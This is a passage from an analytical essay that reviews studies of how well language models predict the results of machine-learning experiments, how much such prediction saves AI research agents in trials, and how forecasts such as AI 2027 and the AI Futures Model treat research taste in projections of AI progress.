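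The model's lead over the best researchers is only two pairs. Its lead over the majority vote is larger, but 45 pairs are too few to measure it well. The researchers also agreed very little with one another. Each matched the majority of their group 75.1 per cent of the time, while five people tossing coins would each do so 69 per cent of the time.

The formula that turns pair accuracy into a correlation gives about 0.31 for the best researchers and 0.44 for the model. With 100 proposals to choose from, the researchers' correlation is worth about three equivalent runs and the model's about four or five. On this evidence, using the model instead of the best researchers would save less than a factor of two in runs.

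To test the model on unpublished ideas, Wen and colleagues used prompting methods from an earlier study in which researchers had spent about 103 hours implementing each idea. The model correctly predicted whether the new idea or its baseline would perform better in 21 of 33 cases (63.6 per cent). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. A model that had only learned how often new prompting methods fail to beat their baselines could also score above chance on this test.

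Such a predictor need not be large. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026) built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on most of them. Under the same two-order rule, the model scored 77.1 per cent on the 869 test pairs, while GPT-5 without this training scored 61.1 per cent.

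The training and test sets shared no ideas, but they came from the same leaderboards and years, so the model could have learned which families of methods tend to do well on each leaderboard. On 705 more recent pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, its accuracy fell to 45.7 per cent and GPT-5's to 46.0. The advantage from training had disappeared, and neither model did better than a consistent but uninformed model would. Some of the learning did carry over to new material, since a version that Mule and colleagues trained to reason before answering scored 67.5 per cent on the test pairs from the earlier study.

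A laboratory choosing experiments needs predictions about its own next problems. The results on new fields and unpublished ideas are therefore the most relevant, but they are also the weakest.

### From the better of two to the best of many

Most of what a research system tries is never published, and much of it is mediocre. Zheng and colleagues built their 18,438 pairs from solutions that AI agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks, including half-finished attempts that ran. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better solution 61.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8 per cent. A rule that always preferred the more complex solution got 50.8 per cent.

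The model predicted more accurately when it was given information about the data. With only the task description and the code, accuracy was 56.7 per cent. Adding statistics about the dataset raised it to 59.0 per cent, and a written report explaining what those statistics implied raised it to 61.3 per cent. Adding a report on an unrelated dataset left accuracy almost unchanged, at 56.8 per cent. So the model's predictions depended, at least in part, on whether a method suited the particular dataset.

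DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two solutions 61.5 per cent of the time, the best of three 43.4 per cent, the best of four 35.0 per cent and the best of five 31.1 per cent. Most of this drop occurs because the chance of guessing correctly falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. An accuracy of 61.5 per cent on pairs corresponds to a correlation of 0.35, and a predictor with that correlation would find the best of five about a third of the time. The model does only slightly worse than this, so its judgement is weak on pairs too, but the weakness is harder to see there because guessing is right half the time. If a predictor with this correlation chose one of 100 proposals to run, the result would be about as good as the best of three random runs.

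Running the code is not a perfect guide either, since the 72.2 per cent accuracy of an agent's own scores corresponds to a correlation of only 0.64. If an agent ran all 100 solutions and kept the one with the best score, that solution would on average be about as good as the best of 12 random solutions whose true quality was known. The comparable figure for the predictor is three. Even a poor predictor is useful here because predicting is so much quicker than running the code.

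### Predicting the size of a change

Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict scores, which show how much better one option is than another and not only which is better. For eight small MLE-bench tasks, they started from a middling solution and had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each propose changes, implement them, and then propose further changes to the resulting solutions. This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 were usable. Five models then read the existing code, its score, the idea and the exact code change, and predicted the new score.

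Outcomes are measured in each task's standard deviations. In a competition about requests for free pizza, adding a column showing whether the giver's username was known improved the score by 2.75. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss of 0.54. On a task about dog breeds, Opus 5.5 predicted that stronger regularisation would lower the score by 1.29, but the change raised it by 1.00.

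The table converts each model's $R^2$ into equivalent runs, using $r = \sqrt{R^2}$ as before:

| Model | $R^2$ | Direction right | Equivalent runs, 100 proposals | Equivalent runs, 1,000 proposals | Average real change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 16 | 53 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 11 | 32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 10 | 27 | 0.68 |
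| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 4 | 7 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 3 | 5 | 0.62 |

A model's accuracy at predicting direction is a poor guide to how useful its choice of experiment is. Opus 5.5 is only 13 percentage points ahead of Kimi K3 on direction, but matching its choice takes about five times as many random runs as matching Kimi K3's.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For ideas that gained two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted a gain of about 1.2 on average. But any imperfect forecaster would show this pattern, because the largest gains come partly from things the forecaster could not foresee. A laboratory sees the prediction before the result, so it needs to know the average real change for a given prediction. If the line fitted to predictions against real changes has slope $b$, the average real change per unit predicted is $R^2/b$.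 For Opus 5.5 that is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, so an idea predicted to gain two standard deviations will gain about 1.6 on average. By this measure all five models predict changes that are too large, and the ideas they recommend will tend to gain less than predicted.

The headline figure of 0.49 probably overstates the models' ability for one reason and understates it for another. To get a good spread of outcomes, the team asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. These had to look like honest proposals, and the predictors were not told which they were, but a capable model may recognise the sort of change that rarely helps. Guessing the direction from each proposer's instruction alone would have been correct about 74 per cent of the time, which is better than two of the five models did.

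A laboratory's list contains few ideas that anyone expects to fail, so its outcomes would be less spread out and harder to rank. If Opus 5.5's errors stayed the same size but the standard deviation of outcomes were a tenth smaller, its $R^2$ would fall to 0.37. Its choice from 100 proposals would then be as good as the best of 10 random runs, instead of the best of 16. If the standard deviation were a fifth smaller, its choice would be only as good as the best of about five.

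However, each idea ran only once, so some of the variation was noise that no model could predict. If noise made up a fifth of the variance, Opus 5.5's correlation with the true effects would be 0.78, and its choice would be worth about 25 random runs. The noise may well be smaller. In a separate check, two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the pairs of results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other.

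Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. With about 34 ideas per task, some of this variation is chance. Still, a laboratory starting on a new problem would not know whether its predictor would be excellent or useless.

Every run stopped within 15 minutes, so a laboratory would have little need to predict the results. None of the runs trained a language model.

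### What records of past experiments add

These models judged each task without having seen any earlier experiments on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much records of earlier experiments help. They ran 2,653 experiments in nine settings, which took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Six settings involve pretraining small language models. The other three cover training models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics and code, and making a trained model run faster.

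Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from each unseen experiment, first from a description of the setting alone and then with records of other experiments from the same setting in its prompt. For comparison, a simple nearest-neighbour method predicted each result from those of the most similar past experiments. The first three columns of correlations are rank correlations between predicted and real gains:

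| Setting | Records | Opus 5, no records | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 with records | Equivalent runs from 100 proposals, without and with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 100 million parameters | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 11 and 54 |
| Pretraining a diffusion model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 5 and 27 |
| Training on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 5 and 17 |
| Training on code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 6 and 11 |
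| Faster inference | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 8 and 48 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a good prior over experiments can exist. Such a prior is also far easier to obtain than the predictor in the earlier example, which a laboratory ran 10,000 experiments to train. In the first row, one chosen run is worth 11 random runs without the 320 records and 54 with them. A laboratory that ran those 320 experiments only for the records would save that many random runs after about eight choices.

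Part of the gain comes from looking up similar cases. In the first row, nearest neighbours beat Opus 5 when it had no records, which suggests that many of the test experiments resembled ones already on file. Records would help less in predicting an experiment with no close precedent.

In a harder test, Opus 5 received only records from other settings. For each of five pretraining settings, it predicted 71 experiments using 244 records from the other four. Wang and colleagues removed those experiments and any near-duplicates from the records. Access to the records raised the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, or from about 12 equivalent runs to 20. Nearest neighbours reached only 0.36.

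One failure shows why similarity was not enough. Switching to an optimiser called Muon improved most settings, so nearest neighbours predicted that a variant of Muon would help in a setting called Nanochat. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made its result worse by 0.036 bits per byte, a measure of error on text. Opus 5, given no records, had predicted that the result would worsen by 0.035.

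The team also checked how well each predictor picked the best three of 16 experiments. With the 100-million-parameter models, three random picks fell short of the best experiment in the group by an average of 0.0132 bits per byte. Opus 5 fell short by 0.0028 without records and by 0.0007 with them. A pool of 16 limits the possible saving in experiments to a factor of about five, and Opus 5 achieved most of that in this setting.

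However, ranking experiments well overall did not always mean finding the best one. On faster inference, Opus 5 with records ranked the whole list better than nearest neighbours did (a correlation of 0.88 against 0.62), but its three picks fell further short of the best option. This can happen because a high correlation can come mostly from spotting the bad ideas.

Records improved predictions more than a better model or longer reasoning did. Across 13 language models on the first setting, rank correlations ran from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without. Without records, raising Opus 5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Bansal and colleagues found more benefit from reasoning, at least for the strongest models. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ rose from 0.35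 at its lowest setting to 0.49 at its highest, which improves its choice from about 9 equivalent runs to 16.

### The distance from AlphaZero's networks

At the correlation of 0.9 that Opus 5 reached with records, one run chosen from a few thousand proposals would be worth a thousand random runs. A system that writes proposals automatically could supply that many. So the thousandfold figure no longer seems absurd, at least for small, familiar kinds of experiment. But the correlation would have to hold among the very best proposals, and the result on faster inference is a reason to doubt that it would.

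Without records, the predictors are well short of what game programs have. AlphaGo's first policy network named the move that an expert had played 57 per cent of the time, out of the hundreds available. A predictor with a correlation of 0.7 would find the best of 100 proposals about a quarter of the time. (The comparison is loose, since an expert's move need not be the best one.)

The larger difference is that AlphaZero's networks guide a search many moves deep, whereas these tests cover one change at a time. Wang and colleagues measured every experiment against a fixed starting recipe, and Bansal and colleagues leave predicting the outcome of a sequence of ideas to future work. A model that predicts the results of single changes well might still be poor at recognizing when a disappointing result is worth building on. Tests of single changes therefore can't show whether savings would multiply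 over many steps, as they do in game search.

All the equivalent runs in this section also use random choice as the baseline. Of the results here, only the 45 pairs in the study by Wen and colleagues compare a model's predictions of research outcomes with those of a group of researchers, and even the best researchers did only somewhat better than chance. If that is typical, random choice may be a fairer stand-in for human judgement than it seems. But the researchers were judging other people's ideas from a summary in nine minutes. Someone who has worked on a codebase for a year and has her own records would probably do much better, as Opus 5 did with records.

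### Whether newer models predict better

Late in 2025, the best model Zheng and colleagues tested had a correlation of about 0.35 on MLE-bench tasks. In October 2026, Opus 5.5 reached 0.7 on tasks from the same benchmark. The later test was probably easier, because it gave the model the current score and the exact code change, and it included ideas that their proposers expected to fail. If both figures measured the same skill, one run chosen by the model from 100 proposals would have gone from being worth 3 random runs to 16 in about a year.

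Within single studies, the evidence that better models predict more accurately is mixed. In tests by Wen and colleagues, training on past results raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52 to 77 per cent, but the older GPT-3.5-turbo's only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent. Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen models with 4 billion to about a trillion parameters and found that accuracy hardly improved beyond 30 billion. Reasoning before answering did help, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 55.9 to 61.3 per cent.

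*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, gives a second-hand account of a test at Anthropic on real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step was judged better than the human researcher's in 50 per cent of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60 per cent. That would be a fast improvement in the skill Jang found missing when he rebuilt AlphaGo with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Like the TASTE labels, these figures are based on someone's opinion of a proposal rather than the result of trying it.

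The simplest way to measure how fast prediction is improving would be to test the models of autumn 2026 on the 18,438 MLE-bench pairs from the 2025 models. The solutions and their true scores are already public, so this would require no new experiments, though newer models may have seen some of the answers in training.

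## Trials in which a predictor chooses which experiments run

A model that predicts results well in a test may still save few experiments. How fast an agent makes progress also depends on what it proposes, how long each run takes and what it does with the result. Several teams have therefore let a predictor choose which experiments to run during an actual search and measured how much sooner the search reaches a given score.

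### Hyperparameters and architectures

The earliest trials tuned hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that researchers fix before training. The usual method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts a score for each untried setting, with a margin of uncertainty, and the program next runs a setting that looks good or informative. The model normally starts each task with almost no information. HyperBO, which Zi Wang and colleagues at Google first described in 2021, trains the model beforehand on results from tens of thousands of training runs in other tuning tasks. On average, HyperBO found good settings at least three times as efficiently as the best rival method.

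AlphaX, which Linnan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018, applied AlphaZero's method almost directly to experiments. It treats designing a neural network as a game in which each move changes the design. MCTS chooses the moves, and a separate network, trained on the designs tested so far, predicts the accuracy of untested ones. The team tested AlphaX on NASBench-101, a public table of results for about 423,000 small networks, which lets researchers look up a design's accuracy instead of training it. To find the best design, random search had to test three times as many designs as AlphaX. Regularised evolution, which makes small changes to good designs and discards the oldest, had to test 2.8 times as many.

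The saving may have been limited to threefold because AlphaX's predictor could learn only from the designs it had already tested, whereas AlphaZero's network had finished training before it played Stockfish. The size of the pool was not the limit, since there were so many designs to choose from.

These systems choose from a fixed set of settings or layers. Researchers have since turned to agents built on language models, which can instead rewrite a whole training program. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of these agents still run every candidate idea to decide which ones to keep.

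### ForeAgent

Zheng and colleagues put their predictor of MLE-bench results into an agent called ForeAgent. It builds on AIDE, an agent that writes a first program, runs it, and then keeps fixing errors or changing the best program so far. ForeAgent works differently only when it tries to improve a program that already runs:

1. It writes ten modified versions of the program without running any of them.
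2. A language model compares the versions in pairs and gives its confidence in each verdict. The agent relies only on verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.7.
3. The agent runs the top-ranked version and continues from the result.

They tested both agents on five scientific tasks, with three runs per task and a limit of 12 hours per run. They report that ForeAgent reached its peak performance in a sixth of the time, explored 3.2 times as many programs and scored 6 per cent better. Scores are the percentage of human contestants that the agent beat:

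| Task | AIDE | ForeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of mRNA vaccines | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Telling icebergs from ships | 47.5 | 53.1 |
| Pressure in a ventilator | 30.8 | 29.5 |
| Finding cacti in aerial photographs | 69.8 | 87.7 |
| Detecting cancer in tissue images | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Average | 69.5 | 73.9 |

The 6 per cent is a relative gain, equal to 4.4 percentage points. Four fifths of the gain comes from the cactus task, where AIDE's three runs had a standard deviation of 16 points. ForeAgent leads AIDE by about one point on the other four tasks together.

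In a further test, ForeAgent ran its two top-ranked versions at each step instead of one, and its average fell to 64.2, below AIDE's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that running more versions exposed the agent to more misleading validation scores. With so few runs, chance may explain the drop just as well. If so, chance could also have produced the gain they report for ForeAgent, since the drop of almost 10 points is more than twice as large.

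### Where a sixfold speed-up could come from

A sixfold saving is surprising for this predictor, which had a correlation of only about 0.35. The best of ten random candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the predictor's choice from ten averages 0.35 × 1.54, or 0.54, standard deviations above it. The better of two random candidates averages 0.56 above, so one chosen run should be worth about two random runs.

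The agents' success rates agree with this estimate. Of AIDE's attempted improvements, 30.4 per cent raised the score on the hidden test data, compared with 53.5 per cent of ForeAgent's. If 30.4 per cent of candidates are real improvements, the Gaussian model predicts that a predictor with a correlation of 0.35 will pick a real improvement from ten candidates about 51 per cent of the time. AIDE needed 3.3 runs per improvement and ForeAgent 1.9, so the predictor reduced the runs needed by a factor of 1.8.

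Much of the remaining speed-up probably came from shorter runs. In 12 hours, AIDE tried 44 programs on average and ForeAgent tried 99.6. That is 2.3 times as many, not 3.2, though the higher figure may be an average of the ratios for the five tasks. The agents seem to have run these programs, because ForeAgent's count rose to 158 when it ran two versions per step. ForeAgent therefore ran more experiments than AIDE in the same time. If both agents used the full 12 hours, AIDE spent about 16 minutes on each program and ForeAgent about 7, including the time to write it.

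The predictor may have filtered out slow programs. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, it preferred a set of decision trees to a large neural network because the dataset was small and the network would probably overfit. In another, it preferred a standard image network to a large pretrained transformer. Choices like these save computing time by making experiments shorter rather than by reducing the number needed.

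Together, 1.8 times fewer runs per success and 2.3 times faster runs would make ForeAgent about four times as fast. How speed was measured could account for the rest of the speedup. An agent that stops improving early has a shorter time to peak, even if its final result is worse, and ForeAgent finished slightly behind AIDE on the ventilator task. On the vaccine and cancer tasks, both agents scored nearly perfectly by the end, so any difference in speed there depends on which happened to find a good program first.

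### Reasoning compared with short pilot runs

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial at Meta, reported in *AI Research Preference Models*. Their agent, AIRA-dojo, had 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip for each of 20 research tasks, and they repeated every task ten times. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs and used a knockout tournament to choose which one to run. The same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and judged the candidates, so the guided agents had no help from a stronger model.

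In the first version, the judge only reasons about the candidates, using their plans and code along with earlier programs from the same search and their scores. In the second version, an agent also runs short pilot experiments before the judge decides. These pilots usually train on less data, make fewer passes over it, or skip combining several models. The agent has about five minutes for each set of pilots, but its prompt gives the limit as 45 minutes because it otherwise tended to stop early.

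The baseline picks one of the candidates at random. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst result of any agent tested and 1 is the best published result:

| How the agent chooses | Score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 | none |
| By reasoning | 0.711 | 14.88 | 1.61 times |
| After pilot runs | 0.729 | 15.50 | 1.55 times |

The hours in the table include the pilot runs but not the judge's reasoning time, which was 0.66 hours per 24-hour run in the first version. If that time was spread evenly over the run, including it lowers the saving only from 1.61 to about 1.57 times.

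Pilot runs delay the agent at first, because they use the same chip as the full experiments, but they improve its choices enough that it ends with a higher score than the agent without them. A laboratory that wants an ordinary result quickly would do about equally well with or without pilots, while one that wants the best result it can get in a day would do better with them. Longer pilots added little in offline tests with GPT-5 as the judge, where extending them from five minutes to four hours raised accuracy on pairs from 78.5 to 84.0 per cent.

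The guided agent has a modest advantage over the agent that chooses experiments at random. When one run of each is compared on a randomly picked task, the guided agent wins about 59 per cent of the time, and the lower confidence limits are just above 50 per cent.

Foster and colleagues also estimated how well a perfect chooser would do. They ran all 15 candidates at each step and kept the one with the best validation score, but counted only that one against the agent's budget. This raised the final score to 0.748, only 0.064 above the baseline. Choosing by reasoning achieved 42 per cent of that gain, and choosing by pilots achieved 70 per cent. As in AlphaZero's matches at long time limits, testing many more options improved the final result only slightly.

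The time savings are smaller than the offline accuracy suggests. With 15 candidates, GPT-5's accuracy implies that one chosen run is as useful as about three random ones if GPT-5 chooses by reasoning alone, and about seven if it chooses after five-minute pilots. But the offline pairs left out near-ties, and Qwen3.6-27B may be a weaker judge than GPT-5. The pilots also took up some of the time they saved, and the agent chose at random whenever it was fixing errors. So a good predictor can lose much of its advantage in a complete research loop.

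### Judgement that gets worse as research proceeds

Improvements also become harder to find as a search goes on. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) examined public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published research papers. In the first two rounds, 70 per cent of its changes helped, by 3.6 per cent on average. From the sixth round on, 43 per cent helped, by only 0.3 per cent on average. Assuming failed changes are discarded, the expected gain from a run fell about twentyfold.

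At that stage, a predictor that perfectly separated the changes that help from those that don't would reduce the runs per success from 2.3 to 1. To save more, it would have to identify which of the helpful changes have unusually large effects. Language models picked the better change 79.5 per cent of the time when one had helped and the other had not, but only 67.4 per cent of the time when both had helped.

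The predictor also became less reliable after several changes had succeeded. Ji and Ding showed language models pairs of proposed changes in both orders, and counted a verdict only if it was the same both times. The verdicts were right 82.8 per cent of the time when the code contained few successful changes, but only 56.9 per cent of the time after three or more, which is not much better than guessing. Yet the models gave verdicts on 85 per cent of pairs in the later stage, up from 76. Nobody assigned changes to early or late stages at random, so the later decisions may simply be harder. Even so, an agent that relies on its own confidence to decide when to skip an experiment could waste the most runs late in a project.

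The models regained most of the lost accuracy when they were given records of only the relevant earlier attempts. Accuracy on late decisions rose to 70.8 per cent with the full history, and to 83.5 per cent when the models were given just a few similar past changes and told whether each had worked. Adding explanations of the failures lowered it to 80.6 per cent, perhaps because the explanations were often wrong.

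Similar past changes are useful evidence about a proposal, but an agent should not use them to rule out a whole line of work. In one of Ji and Ding's searches, reducing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from 0.20 to 0.15 made the result worse. Raising it to 0.25, 0.30 and then 0.35 improved the result each time. An agent that stopped adjusting weight decay after the first failure would have missed all three improvements.

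### What selection and memory each save

Ji and Ding then built the predictor and the selective memory into a loop that proposes five changes and runs one. They compared it with a loop that proposes a single change and runs it, across 100 runs on each of three tasks, with five repetitions.

The first task was to pretrain a small language model with Nanochat. Two intermediate versions of the loop separate the effects of proposing more ideas, choosing between them and remembering past results:

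| Version of the loop | Average improvement after 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Propose one change and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose several and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose several and run the predictor's choice | 8.4% |
| The same, with memory of similar attempts | 10.7% |

Proposing several changes helped only when the loop also chose between them. This helps interpret ForeAgent's results, because Zheng and colleagues did not test an agent that wrote ten programs and ran one at random.

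By its thirtieth run, the full loop had improved Nanochat by 8.9 per cent, more than the basic loop achieved in 100 runs. That is at least a 3.3-fold saving in runs, and the maximum when choosing one change from five is fivefold. However, much of the early lead came from trying a smaller batch size (the amount of data in each training step) sooner. The basic loop also improved little after its fiftieth run, and comparing 30 runs with 50 instead of 100 gives a saving of about 1.7-fold.

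The other two tasks had no single change as important as this. In image classification, the full loop needed 54 runs to match the basic loop's final result, a 1.9-fold reduction. In time-series forecasting, it needed 63, a 1.6-fold reduction. The advantage on both tasks appeared mainly in the second half of the search, when improvements were scarce. These figures count training runs and exclude the computing used to propose and compare changes.

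### Skipping experiments whose results seem clear

An agent can also save computing by accepting a predicted result instead of running the experiment. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict everything a program would print, including error messages and its validation score. An agent can use a predicted error message to fix a program without running it.

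At each step, the agent considers four candidate programs and selects one using the predictions. If the model is confident about that program's result, the agent accepts the prediction and moves on. Otherwise it runs the program. Regardless of confidence, the agent runs any selected program that is predicted to set a new best score, so that a final submission never depends on a prediction alone, and skips any that is predicted to exceed the time limit.

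One of the selection rules resembles AlphaZero's. It picks the candidate with the highest

$$v + \beta u,$$

where $v$ is the predicted gain, $u$ is the model's uncertainty about whether the program will run properly, and $\beta$ sets how much the agent explores. Suppose program A has a predicted gain of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while program B has 0.08 and 0.20. With $\beta = 0.5$, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.18, so the agent picks B. This gives a program that the model has underestimated another chance. In a separate comparison with $\beta = 1$, the bonus raised the average percentile on the human leaderboard from 38.6 to 45.4.

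Ko and colleagues tested five ways of selecting programs on 17 MLE-bench tasks, with three 12-hour runs each. Accepting the model's confident predictions reduced the time spent running programs by 30 to 40 per cent, with similar final results. Part of this saving comes from running fewer programs, regardless of which ones are skipped. In a separate eight-hour test, an agent that used the model's confidence spent 19 per cent less time running programs than one that skipped programs at random, and finished with a similar score.

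The predictor was trained on 497,056 earlier runs of the same 17 tasks. Over half of those runs had crashed, so many were probably short. Even if they averaged one minute each, they would have taken about 8,300 hours. Skipping experiments saves about three hours per trial, so a laboratory that made those runs only to train the predictor would need roughly 2,800 trials to recover the time. A laboratory that already has the records would not have to spend that time, but nobody has measured the saving on tasks outside the predictor's training data. On three such tasks, it predicted a program's output correctly 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent on tasks it was trained on.

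### The largest saving

To measure the value of selection fairly, a trial should compare two searches that differ only in how they choose experiments, or compare a new method with the strongest existing one. It should also count runs or computing time needed to reach the same result. These are the savings measured so far:

| Trial | Compared with | Saving | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperBO | Best rival tuning method | At least 3 times | Needs results from earlier tuning |
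| AlphaX | Regularised evolution | 2.8 times | Looked up results for small networks |
| AlphaX | Random search | 3 times | Weak baseline |
| ForeAgent (Zheng and colleagues) | AIDE | 6 times in time to peak; 1.8 times in runs per improvement | Five tasks; programs also ran faster |
| Reasoning (Foster and colleagues) | Random choice in the same agent | 1.6 times | Excludes time spent reasoning |
| Pilot runs (Foster and colleagues) | Random choice in the same agent | 1.55 times | One benchmark and one agent |
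| Nanochat (Ji and Ding) | Same loop without selection or special memory | At least 3.3 times | Much of it from one change |
| Image classification (Ji and Ding) | Same loop without selection or special memory | 1.9 times | Five repetitions |
| Time-series forecasting (Ji and Ding) | Same loop without selection or special memory | 1.6 times | Five repetitions |
| Skipping runs (Ko and colleagues) | Same agent without skipping | 1.4 to 1.7 times | Trained on 497,056 runs of the same tasks |

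The largest saving against a fair baseline is slightly more than threefold, on Nanochat, and HyperBO's is about as large. For agents that write their own programs, a factor of about 1.6 is better supported, because it comes from 20 tasks with ten repetitions each and the other two tasks in Ji and Ding's study gave similar figures.

None of the recent trials could have found a very large saving from one choice. The agents chose from 4, 5, 10 or 15 candidates at a time, so even perfect selection could have made one run worth at most 15 random ones. Larger pools seem to help. In Foster and colleagues' offline tests, the chosen candidate's lead over the average grew as the agent wrote more candidates. A trial with a thousand proposals per step would test the larger claim far better, if the proposals were really different.

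## What researchers and forecasting models assume about experiment selection

The trials so far ran on single chips or small models. The only evidence about whole laboratories, with hundreds of researchers and runs that last weeks, is researchers' judgements and forecasting models built partly on them. Neither can confirm a saving. But researchers at AI companies have seen the results of many large unpublished experiments, and forecasters have to state in their models how good they expect experiment selection to become.

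### Research taste in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario of very fast AI progress that appeared in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain the numbers behind its last stages. They divide AI research into experiment selection (thinking of experiments, ranking them and interpreting the results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring them). They then estimate how much faster software would improve at each of four milestones than it would without AI help, if compute stayed roughly constant:

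| Milestone | Ability | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Implements experiments as well as the best engineer, 30 times faster and in many copies | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also matches the best human researcher at selection | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far better than the best human researcher | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times |

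In this forecast, the superhuman coder writes code about 100 times faster, but progress speeds up only fivefold because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. AI systems that also choose experiments as well as the best human speed up progress by another factor of five, and systems that far exceed human researchers speed it up by a further factor of ten. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from research skills other than coding.

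The factor of 25 rests mainly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. In one survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland, eight researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. The later steps are even less certain. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for the time humans would need without AI help runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

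They also mention AlphaGo, but as evidence of how quickly researchers overcome obstacles, not of how much search a trained network saves. They expect that if the step from coder to researcher needs a scientific advance, it would take years rather than decades, since "we went from AlphaGo to EfficientZero in about a decade". (EfficientZero is a later program that learns games from far less play.)

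### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), better research taste would be the main cause of any explosive progress in AI software. Once coding is abundant, more of it adds little, because the supply of compute for experiments becomes the limit. The model treats taste as the value that a project gets from each experiment:

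$$\text{research effort} = T \times X,$$

where $T$ is taste and $X$ is the throughput of experiments, which depends on coding labour and compute.

The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. If the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve, that researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The evidence for this pattern is a survey with 12 responses, which implied that a standard deviation multiplies taste by about as much among the very best researchers as it does across the upper half.

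The model then applies the pattern to AI systems beyond the human range, with an upper limit that slows the rise. The gap between its superintelligent AI researcher and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median. Ignoring the upper limit, that puts the AI researcher about 9 standard deviations above the median, with a taste of about 50. Nobody has observed a researcher like this, and a survey about human colleagues can't show whether the factor of 1.5 still holds that far above the median.

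In the model, compute's contribution to throughput is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.65, so cutting compute by a factor of 1,000 cuts that contribution by a factor of 89. If the coding contribution fell by the same factor, a laboratory of median researchers would need its taste to rise to 89 times the median to keep up the same research effort. That is 10.6 standard deviations above the median, or 7.5 above the 99.9th percentile.

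Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that AI systems gain about one human standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute. At that rate, a gain of 7.5 standard deviations would take about 30 million times as much effective compute. But the estimate comes partly from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams, and exam results may be a poor measure of how well a system chooses experiments.

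Better taste could also speed up its own improvement. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency $S$ doubles taste $m$ times, while ideas become harder to find at a rate $\beta$. With throughput held constant, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to

$$S^{m-\beta}.$$

If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, growth keeps accelerating even with no extra coding or compute. When $\beta = 0.4$, each doubling of efficiency makes growth 7 per cent faster if $m = 0.5$ and 7 per cent slower if $m = 0.3$. Lifland's parameters give a 38 per cent chance that $m$ is larger than $\beta$. Redwood Research's rate would put $m$ at only 0.18.

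The builders adjust the model's results using their own judgement. The model gives a 43 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within three years. Lifland raised this to 60 per cent, partly because AI projects might move to research that needs less compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of the parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

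### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give a company 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate compute.

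Most of the five thought that the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. They expected overall progress to be somewhere between 2 and 20 times faster, though they were very unsure. These are their separate estimates:

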